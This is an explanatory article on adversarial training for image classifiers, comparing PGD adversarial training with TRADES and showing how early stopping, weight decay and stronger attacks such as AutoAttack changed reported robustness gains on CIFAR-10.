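# Undertuned baselines and the strength of well-tuned PGD adversarial training

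## Adversarial training, TRADES and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs often fails when someone alters each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training alters the training images in the same way and teaches the network to label them correctly. The standard version dates from 2017. Researchers have since proposed many variants, usually reporting scores a few percentage points above the standard version. From 2020 on, several groups retrained the standard version with more careful settings and recovered much of that difference without any new method. The reported gains therefore depend on each network's training settings and the strength of the attack used to test it, which papers often leave to an appendix.

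### Adversarial examples and the usual test

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. Take an image $x$ that it correctly puts in class $c$. An adversarial example is an altered image $z$, close to $x$, that it puts in some other class. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the conditions are

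$$\arg\max_k \, g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $g_k$ is the score for class $k$, $d(x,z)$ is the distance between the two images and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. The last condition keeps $z$ a valid image, with all $d$ of its pixel values between 0 and 1.

The distance and limit are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the lack of a precise threat model as a flaw that can invalidate a robustness claim. In the work relevant here, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows the whole network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting), and may change the image only within the limit.

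The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Distance means the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and the limit is 8/255. Each image stores the red, green and blue values of every pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of the image's 3,072 numbers by at most 8 in either direction. Some papers write the limit as 0.031, which is slightly smaller. Changes this small should not alter the true label. Resisting them is a narrow notion of robustness, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) calls it necessary but not sufficient.

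Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation, and robust error is 100% minus that share. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

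### PGD adversarial training

The standard method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Their method looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

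The loss $L$ is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label $y$. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation is the training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the method approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) PGD starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats the step

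$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. The clipping is the projection: it pulls back any value that has gone too far.

If a pixel has a value of 100, the step size is 2/255 and the limit is 8/255, the pixel moves 2 levels per step and must stay between 92 and 108. A random start might add 5 levels, giving 105. At the first step the gradient is positive, meaning that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, so the value rises to 107. At the second step the gradient is positive again, but 109 would exceed the limit, so the projection sets the value to 108. By the third step the other pixels have changed too, the gradient for this pixel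 has turned negative, and the value drops to 106. Ten steps can move a pixel 20 levels in total, which is enough to cross the allowed range of 16 levels.

For each batch of images, training runs PGD against the current network and then makes an ordinary weight update on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, and 10 steps of the same size later became common. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step. At this limit, the networks they trained against that attack learned to resist it but had no robustness to PGD. PGD's extra steps slow training because each needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

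Their large CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered test images (its clean accuracy), 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Later comparisons mostly use ResNet-18, a fairly small network, or a Wide ResNet such as WRN-34-10, which has 34 layers and a width factor of 10.

### TRADES

The best-known early successor is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts. The first is natural error, the images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The second is boundary error, the images that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to push them across. PGD-AT (PGD adversarial training) handles both at once by training on perturbed images alone, whereas TRADES gives each part its own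 term. In the notation of Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. In the second, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the network's predictions with and without the perturbation. The second term does not use the true label, so only the first term penalizes a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere.

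The weight $\beta$ sets how much consistency matters relative to clean accuracy. If the network gives a photograph of a cat 80% for "cat" and 20% for "dog", and the worst perturbation shifts this to 60% and 40%, the clean term is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.10. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is less than half the clean term. With $\beta = 6$, the usual setting, the penalty is 0.63, nearly three times the clean term, although the perturbation has not changed the predicted label.

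Zhang and colleagues, who write $1/\lambda$ for this weight, measured its effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. At a weight of 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy was 26.53%. At 1 the figures were 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 they were 81.72% and 50.64%. The weight therefore lets TRADES users give up clean accuracy for robust accuracy, and the PGD-AT loss has no equivalent parameter. Comparing the two methods on robust accuracy alone omits how much clean accuracy each one lost.

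### Why the attack matters

For years most papers measured robust accuracy with PGD itself, run for 10 or 20 steps (PGD-10, PGD-20). This can overstate robustness because a fixed step size may keep the search from finding the worst perturbation, and because the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes when the network is very confident.

The second problem is a case of gradient masking. A network masks its gradients when they do not point usefully towards adversarial examples, so weak gradient-based attacks fail even though such examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several ways defences produce this effect, sometimes unintentionally. The simplest way is to multiply all the class scores by a thousand. Every decision stays the same, but the probability of the chosen class becomes so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, and PGD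 has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found one published CIFAR-10 model close to this state. An improved PGD attack on cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.67%, while their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. It counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the model's output scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

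Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one model, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. The PGD-AT model of Mądry and colleagues fell from a published 47.04% to 44.04%, TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%, and one other defence from 66.9% to 26.93%. Overstating two defences by three points each has little effect on a comparison between them, but overstating one much more than the other can reverse the result. This can also happen with variants of adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, which gives misclassified images special treatment in the loss, and its robust accuracy fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under stronger attacks.

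AutoAttack has been the standard measure since 2020, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as such. It too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one model in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered the measured robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Many papers now report both PGD and AutoAttack figures, which are not interchangeable. *ExGrad* (2026) reports that a WRN-34-10 trained with PGD-AT has a robust accuracy of 55.21% under PGD-20 and 51.84% under AutoAttack.

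### The training settings

The formulas above do not specify the settings of the training run, so anyone who implements PGD-AT has to choose them. Several of these settings come up repeatedly in the dispute over baselines.

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, and its schedule determines when that size shrinks. A common schedule starts at 0.1 and divides the rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150 out of 200, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls the network's weights towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, it shrinks the weights by 0.005% per update, or about 2% over an epoch in batches of 128. Published methods have also used $1 \times 10^{-4}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and this small difference turned out to matter.

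Batch normalisation, a standard component of these networks, rescales internal signals by their mean and variance. In train mode it takes these from the current batch, and in eval mode from a running average. Networks normally use train mode for training and eval mode for testing, but adversarial training also runs the network to craft attacks, and papers differ on which mode to use for that step. TRADES used eval mode, and Mądry and colleagues used train mode. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) favours eval mode, because in train mode every intermediate PGD step updates the running average and blurs it.

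Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the true class from 100% to, say, 90% and spreads the rest over the other classes. This discourages extreme confidence. It may also mask gradients, so confirming a robustness gain from it requires a strong attack.

The remaining two settings concern which weights to keep. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images peaks, often soon after the first learning rate cut, and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named this robust overfitting, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still treats it as a central failure mode.

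Early stopping is the direct remedy. It saves the weights as training proceeds and keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, not the last one. Some papers choose the checkpoint on the test set, which lets the test images influence the result. Weight averaging keeps a second copy, $\theta'$, of the weights $\theta$ and sets $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$ after every update. The evaluation uses this copy, which reflects roughly the last 200 updates when $\tau = 0.995$.

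These settings aren't specific to any method, so anyone who tunes them for a new loss could also tune them for PGD-AT. Reported results for PGD-AT vary a good deal from paper to paper. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with it on CIFAR-10 and got 48.51% under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 44.28% for its PGD-AT baseline with the same network, dataset and perturbation limit. That baseline's clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher, so part of the gap may come from trading robust accuracy for clean accuracy. Still, the second figure is much easier for a new method to beat than the first, so a reported improvement is hard to interpret without knowing how well the baseline was tuned.

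## 2017 to 2019: new methods compared with an inherited recipe

Papers proposing new training methods in these years usually used PGD-AT as their main baseline. The PGD-AT result they reported often came from the original 2017 network, or from a new network trained in much the same way. Few comparisons held the training settings fixed, so a new method's lead could have come from its loss function, its settings or both.

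### The 2017 recipe

Mądry and colleagues used the common 200-epoch schedule, with learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. They trained in batches of 128 images with a weight decay of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and kept the final weights. This recipe produced the CIFAR-10 network that scored 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

Their experiments mostly addressed other questions. To check that PGD comes close to the worst perturbation, they started it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They also varied the network's size and the attack used in training. They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it, so they did not present 45.8% as the limit of PGD-AT. But they released their code and invited others to attack the trained network, which made the recipe and the score easy to reuse.

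### Settings behind 21 methods

Pang and colleagues later collected the CIFAR-10 training settings of 21 methods, including PGD-AT, from the papers or, where necessary, the code. Twelve date from 2019 or earlier and nine from 2020. Batch sizes range from 32 to 256, training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs, and initial learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3. Nine methods use a weight decay of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, eight use $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and four use $1 \times 10^{-4}$.

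The most common weight decay, $2 \times 10^{-4}$, was probably inherited from the 2017 recipe, to which Pang and colleagues trace its popularity in adversarial training. In deep learning generally, $5 \times 10^{-4}$ is a standard choice. Two of the other 20 methods match the 2017 recipe on every setting in the survey. The code for one of them is in a repository with the same name as the one Mądry and colleagues released, so it may have started as a copy.

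The table below shows seven of the 21 methods. Besides PGD-AT and TRADES, it includes:

- curriculum adversarial training, which strengthens the training attack gradually
- local linearization, which encourages the loss to change almost linearly around each image
- feature scattering, which perturbs the images in a batch jointly and without their labels
- level-set control, which acts on the position of the decision boundary
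- fast adversarial training, which uses a single attack step

The last column is a calculation from the batch size, the number of epochs and the 50,000 training images.

| Method | Initial learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Weight decay | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (2017) | 0.1 | 200 | 128 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 78,000 |
| Curriculum (2018) | 0.1 | 300 | 200 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 75,000 |
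| TRADES (2019) | 0.1 | 76 | 128 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 30,000 |
| Local linearization (2019) | 0.1 | 110 | 256 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 22,000 |
| Feature scattering (2019) | 0.1 | 200 | 60 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 167,000 |
| Level-set control (2019) | 0.01 | 100 | 32 | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 156,000 |
| Fast (2020) | up to 0.2 | 30 | 128 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 12,000 |

Some of this variation is deliberate, since fast adversarial training uses a short run to save time. It is less clear why feature scattering should need more than seven times as many weight updates as local linearization, and a comparison of their scores would include any effect of that difference.

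The settings also interact, because how much weight decay shrinks the weights depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on the weight decay value. Under plain gradient descent, the level-set settings shrink the weights by about 0.16% in the first epoch, and the 2017 recipe shrinks them by about 0.8%. The shrinkage can therefore differ more between two papers than their stated weight decays do. Experiments from 2020 on found that changing weight decay alone can change robust accuracy by several points.

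Authors paid more attention to network architecture than to settings such as weight decay and stopping time, which a reader sometimes had to open the code to find. Pang and colleagues found that papers using the same architecture still differed widely in these other settings. Architecture probably got more attention because Mądry and colleagues had shown that larger networks resist attacks better, so a paper that gave its own method a bigger network than the baseline would have invited an obvious objection.

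### The TRADES comparison

Zhang and colleagues made a fairly close comparison by the standards of the time. They describe their network, a WRN-34-10, as the architecture that Mądry and colleagues used. Their batch size, initial learning rate and weight decay also match the 2017 recipe.

TRADES and the 2017 PGD-AT recipe stopped training at different points. Zhang and colleagues report training TRADES for 100 epochs, but according to Pang and colleagues, the TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped at epoch 76. The 2017 recipe continued for another 100 epochs after its first learning-rate cut. Because of robust overfitting, the comparison probably used TRADES near its best point and PGD-AT well past its own. Rice and colleagues reported in 2020 that stopping PGD-AT early recovered nearly all the gains of newer methods.

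The training attacks differed in smaller ways. TRADES used ten steps, each slightly smaller than the seven in the 2017 recipe, and started them very close to the clean image.

With $\beta = 6$, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 56.61% under 20-step PGD, against 47.04% for PGD-AT, a reported gain of 9.6 points. The baseline figure appears to come from another paper. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues list the models they trained or tested themselves and credit the remaining figures to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their list does not include PGD-AT on CIFAR-10.

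Reusing an old number did not by itself inflate the reported gain much. For a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained their own WRN-34-10 with PGD-AT, and it scored 47.66% under the same attack. Using that score would have reduced the gain only to 9.0 points. Retraining a baseline is not the same as tuning it, because a new run with the old stopping time would be expected to score close to the old one.

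Part of the gain also came at the expense of clean accuracy. The two published TRADES settings compare with the quoted baseline as follows:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With $\beta = 1$, TRADES has higher clean and robust accuracy than the baseline, but its lead in robust accuracy is only 2.1 points. Most of the headline gain appears at $\beta = 6$, where clean accuracy is 2.4 points below the baseline. Neither row is corrected for the difference in stopping time.

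Two other results in the paper do not depend on the old baseline. Zhang and colleagues retrained three earlier methods with the same setup as TRADES, including the batch size and learning rate. One method, which is similar to PGD-AT, adds the loss on perturbed images to the loss on clean images. It reached 85.25% clean accuracy and 45.89% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 10.7 points below that of TRADES, at almost the same clean accuracy. This is better evidence for the TRADES loss than the headline comparison, although settings that suit TRADES may not suit the older loss equally well.

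The other result comes from the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where a TRADES entry placed first among about 2,000 submissions. Rival teams attacked each model without seeing its weights, and on average they needed perturbations 11.41% larger to fool the TRADES entry than to fool the runner-up. The contest used a different dataset and ranked complete systems, so the win shows that TRADES could produce a strong model, but not how much the loss contributed.

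### Weak attacks inflated other gains

A weak attack can also make a new method look better than it is. This problem was common. When Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack, all but one scored below their published figures. They used the original trained networks where available and otherwise retrained from the released code. All nine results they tested from defences with a random component also fell, seven of them by more than ten points.

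For the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at a limit of 8/255, the median drop was 4.0 points. Fourteen models lost between 2 and 6 points, nine lost between 11 and 40, and the other two barely changed. One would expect a somewhat better attack to cause a drop of a few points on a network that really is robust. The large drops suggest another cause, usually gradient masking.

Feature scattering, for example, had a published robust accuracy of 60.6%. AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD did no better than the original test, leaving the accuracy at 64.42%. The version with the rescaling-invariant loss reduced it to 37.29%, and the full ensemble reduced it to 36.64%. A test that relied on cross-entropy attacks could have looked careful and still missed most of the adversarial examples.

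Adding steps to the same attack doesn't necessarily help either. Zhang and colleagues found that going from 20 to 1,000 PGD steps lowered the TRADES score only from 56.61% to 56.43%. They also released the network for others to attack. The table of results, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization)*, a page from an index of open-source software, lists lower scores from different kinds of attack: 53.44% from FAB in June 2019, 53.08% from AutoAttack, and 52.92% from the strongest entry, in December 2020. Later attacks therefore improved only slightly on AutoAttack, at least for this network.

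Careful evaluation could avoid the problem even before AutoAttack existed. "Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" tested its model with a PGD variant that used 200 steps and 180 restarts. AutoAttack later came within 0.03 points of the published figure with much less computation.

These corrections changed the ranking of methods. Of the 25 models, 16 had published scores above the original PGD-AT network's 47.04%. Under AutoAttack, seven of those 16 fell below PGD-AT's new score of 44.04%. The model with the highest published score was one of the seven, dropping from 68.7% to 36.45%.

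### Re-scoring and retuning

Weak evaluation and undertuning both exaggerate a new method's lead. A stronger attack corrects for weak evaluation mainly by lowering the new method's score, while retuning corrects for undertuning by raising the baseline's score. The next table shows how the stronger attack changed four reported leads over PGD-AT. It includes metric learning, a 2019 method that adds a loss on distances between the network's internal representations. The TRADES figures use the slightly smaller limit of 0.031.

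| Method | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Published lead over PGD-AT | Lead under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.04% | 44.04% | | |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Local linearization | 52.81% | 52.84% | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| Metric learning | 50.03% | 47.41% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Feature scattering | 60.60% | 36.64% | 13.6 | −7.4 |

Feature scattering's lead was an artefact of the attack used to measure it. TRADES kept its lead under better measurement, since its score and PGD-AT's fell by almost the same amount. Local linearization's lead grew, because only the baseline's published score had been too high.

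AutoAttack can't reveal an undertuned baseline, because it tests each network as its authors trained it. The PGD-AT network that scores 44.04% was trained with the weight decay and stopping time used in 2017. Pang and colleagues warn that ranking released networks may also underrate a good new idea whose authors chose poor settings. To work out how much of the nine-point TRADES lead came from its loss, researchers had to retrain PGD-AT with a better stopping time.

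## 2020: plain PGD training with early stopping catches up with TRADES

Rice and colleagues posted the results of this experiment in February 2020. They trained PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 for the full 200 epochs, tracked its robustness throughout, and found a checkpoint that matched the published TRADES result without changing the loss function. In their abstract, they make a much broader claim, that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all" recent improvements on adversarial training, but they tested this directly only for TRADES.

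### The comparison with TRADES

Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with the common 200-epoch schedule and a 10-step training attack, and reported robust error (lower is better). Robust error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone tracking only clean accuracy would have had no reason to stop early.

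The published robust error for TRADES was 43.4%. Rice and colleagues reran the TRADES code for the same 200 epochs instead of its short schedule, and it overfitted too. Its robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training, so its published score also depended on stopping early.

Some of these figures come from different attacks. For a matched comparison, Rice and colleagues tested PGD-AT with the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues had used for TRADES. They also tested both methods with their own, slightly stronger version of PGD.

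| Model | Robust error, TRADES authors' attack | Robust error, Rice and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, best checkpoint | 42.3% | 43.2% |
| TRADES, as published | 43.4% | |
| TRADES, rerun, best checkpoint | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| PGD-AT, end of training | | 51.4% |
| TRADES, rerun, end of training | | 50.6% |

(The text of the paper sets the 50.6% beside 44.1%, while an appendix sets it beside 45.0%. The second pairing seems more likely to use a single attack, and it puts the cost of overtraining TRADES at 5.6 points.)

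At their best checkpoints, PGD-AT leads the rerun TRADES by 1.8 points under either attack, and its clean error is 2 points lower. At the end of training, TRADES leads by 0.8 points. Both gaps are far smaller than the nine points Zhang and colleagues reported. TRADES has a large lead, 6.4 points in these runs, only when an early-stopped TRADES is compared with a fully trained PGD-AT, which is roughly what the 2019 comparison did.

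The 1.8 points do not prove that PGD-AT is the better method. The best-checkpoint figures don't show how much results vary between training runs, and the settings still differed. PGD-AT used a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, whereas the TRADES code used $2 \times 10^{-4}$, a difference that Pang and colleagues later found to matter. Gowal and colleagues also found that TRADES improves on a strong PGD-AT baseline.

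PGD-AT probably did not benefit from a larger network. Rice and colleagues describe the shared architecture as a WRN-28-10, but Zhang and colleagues used the deeper WRN-34-10 for TRADES, so if the depths really differed, PGD-AT had the smaller network.

The overfitting also occurred on datasets other than CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, robust error rose from 39.0% at the best checkpoint to 45.6% at the end of training, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 71.9% to 78.6%. For ImageNet, a much larger dataset, Rice and colleagues continued training a released network at a limit of 4/255. Its robust error first fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose to an average of 85.5%, although the results were very noisy.

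### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

The best checkpoints above were chosen for having the lowest error on the test images. This is a flaw, because each measured error is partly luck, and picking the lowest of many favours checkpoints that got lucky.

With 10,000 test images and a robust error near 45%, the standard error is about 0.5 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally robust and their measurement errors were independent, the one with the lowest measured error would look about 0.9 points better than it really was. The true bias should be smaller, because the checkpoints are all tested on the same images and so share much of their measurement error.

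Rice and colleagues checked this with a ResNet-18. They held out 1,000 training images, chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those images, and only then evaluated it on the test set. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Robust error measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but this is precise enough to find a good checkpoint because the lowest robust error is several points below the error at the end of training. They give no such figure for the Wide ResNet, but a similar 0.2-point increase in error would barely change how it compares with TRADES.

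TRADES training always stopped at epoch 76, which avoided choosing a checkpoint for each run. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) describes five TRADES runs in which this was a good choice, with the best checkpoint at epoch 76 three times and at epochs 77 and 79 in the other two. A fixed stopping point can still leak information from the test set if someone originally chose it using the test set.

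Rice and colleagues urged others to use held-out images, but reporting the best test result remained common. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports the highest robustness each defence reached at any checkpoint, separately for each attack, so the figures in one row may not all come from the same network. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports the best test result, but its main comparison includes the last checkpoint's result too, so readers can at least see how much depends on when training stops.

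### Other remedies for overfitting

Early stopping discards the second half of a training run, so it is natural to ask whether something else could prevent the overfitting in the first place. Rice and colleagues tried five alternatives on a ResNet-18:

- an $\ell_1$ penalty on the absolute size of the weights
- an $\ell_2$ penalty, which is weight decay, at a range of strengths
- cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image
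- mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels
- extra data, in the form of 500,000 further images labelled by an ordinary classifier

Where a remedy had a strength to set, they searched over several values and reported the best.

| Remedy | Robust error, end of training | Lowest robust error | Clean error at that checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% (chosen on held-out images) | 46.7% | 18.2% |
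| $\ell_1$ penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 55.2% or 51.4% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% | 19.0% |
| Extra data | 47.1% | 40.2% | 17.2% |

(The paper gives both figures for the $\ell_2$ penalty. Either is well above the result for early stopping.)

None of the remedies beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalties strong enough to remove the overfitting made the network worse overall, and weaker ones didn't remove it. Combining a penalty, cutout or mixup with early stopping lowered robust error by at most 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from luck in choosing the checkpoint. However, the best checkpoint with the $\ell_2$ penalty had 3.3 points lower error on clean images.

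Extra data was the exception. Combined with early stopping, it reduced robust error to 40.2%, 6.5 points below early stopping alone. But with extra data, robust error varied by almost 10 points between epochs late in training, so choosing the best epoch on the test set may understate the error more here than in the other results. Some of that variation reflects real differences between checkpoints, which could also be detected on held-out images, and a gain of 6.5 points is unlikely to be all luck. The gain comes from more images and about twice the computation per epoch, though, so it isn't evidence for a better loss function.

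Changing the learning-rate schedule did not solve the problem. More gradual schedules gave smoother curves, but their best checkpoints were worse than those of the usual schedule with sudden cuts. The most useful adjustment, cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01, lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%.

A short training run can have the effect of early stopping even when nobody describes it that way. Rice and colleagues trained a network against a single-step attack for 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, and its final robust error was 53.2%. The best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run reached 53.7%. Published methods used anywhere from 30 to 300 epochs, so some probably benefited from early stopping while their baselines did not.

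### "Virtually all" recent gains

Rice and colleagues cite four papers for this claim. They reran TRADES but give no figures for logit pairing, feature denoising or ME-Net. They put the claim even more strongly in the description of their code, where one heading reads "No algorithmic improvements over PGD-based adversarial training". The three remaining cases are quite different from one another.

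Logit pairing penalizes a network for giving different class scores to paired images, such as a clean image and its perturbed version. The paper cited for it, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, is a critique. In it, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that two variants that need less computation provided no real robustness. The main variant raised robust accuracy somewhat on CIFAR-10, from 7.3% to 10.5% at twice the usual perturbation limit, when half of the training images were clean. With training on perturbed images alone, as in PGD-AT, it gave no improvement (6.7% without pairing, 6.4% with it), so these results show almost no gain for early stopping to match.

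ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, which is assumed to disrupt the perturbation. *ME-Net* (2019) reports a robust accuracy of 52.8% with a ResNet-18, against 45.0% for PGD-AT. The early-stopped ResNet-18 of Rice and colleagues reached 53.3%, so early stopping seems to beat ME-Net on published numbers, although the ME-Net test used 1,000 attack steps and theirs used 10. When Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the ME-Net model, its robust accuracy fell to 26.3%, far below even the original PGD-AT network. Early stopping does beat ME-Net, but mainly because ME-Net's reported gain was an artefact of the attack used to test it.

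The claim leaves open the case of feature denoising, which adds blocks to the network that smooth its internal representations. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compares a ResNet-152 with and without these blocks on ImageNet, using the same training system for both. Against a 2,000-step PGD attack, the blocks raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.6%. The baseline was a new network trained with the same care, so an unfair stopping time is a less obvious explanation for the gain than it was for TRADES. The attack also differed from those in Rice and colleagues' experiments, since it allowed changes of up to 16/255 and aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. Early stopping might well have helped both networks, and these results don't show whether it would have closed the 3.4-point gap.

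So the experiments support the narrower claim that early stopping removes TRADES's reported lead under PGD. This result was still important because TRADES was the strongest and best known of the four on CIFAR-10.

### The ranking under AutoAttack

The evaluation also used PGD, and this was its weak point. Rice and colleagues acknowledged that their attack was not the strongest possible, but considered it good enough for studying overfitting. It is less suited to ranking two methods whose scores differ by only a point or two.

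AutoAttack provided a stronger test within weeks. On 10 April 2020, Rice and colleagues announced that their PGD-AT model ranked fifth on AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and first among models trained without extra data. This ranking supports the broad claim better than their own experiments, because it compares early-stopped PGD-AT with many released models under one attack. Their model had 53.42% robust accuracy, against 53.08% for TRADES and 44.04% for the original PGD-AT network.

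When Croce and Hein used only their cross-entropy version of PGD as the attack, the early-stopped PGD-AT model scored 57.00% and TRADES scored 55.28%, a lead of 1.7 points. The full ensemble of attacks reduced that lead to 0.3 points, so the PGD attack alone had overestimated the robustness of PGD-AT more than that of TRADES.

The early-stopped model also had the advantage of being twice as wide as the TRADES model. Croce and Hein's code page, *AutoAttack* (2020), lists it as a WRN-34-20, while TRADES used a WRN-34-10. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, doubling the width lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8%. If doubling the width also adds 1.4 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a PGD-AT network of the same width as TRADES would score about 52%, roughly one point below it. That agrees with the 51.84% that *ExGrad* reports for PGD-AT on a WRN-34-10. By this estimate,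 better training settings closed about eight points of TRADES's nine-point lead over the 2017 network.

Early stopping also helps under attacks stronger than PGD. The wider network's best checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.42% under AutoAttack, while its final weights had 51.2% under PGD. A stronger attack could only have lowered the second figure, so early stopping gained this network at least 2.2 points. The absolute scores should be treated with more caution, especially on other datasets. The CIFAR-100 model fell from a reported 28.1% to 18.95% under AutoAttack.

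Tuning also helped TRADES. Pang and colleagues raised its AutoAttack score to about 54% on a WRN-34-10 by changing only the weight decay, which put it back ahead of the wider PGD-AT model.

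## 2020 to 2021: weight decay and other settings change the ranking

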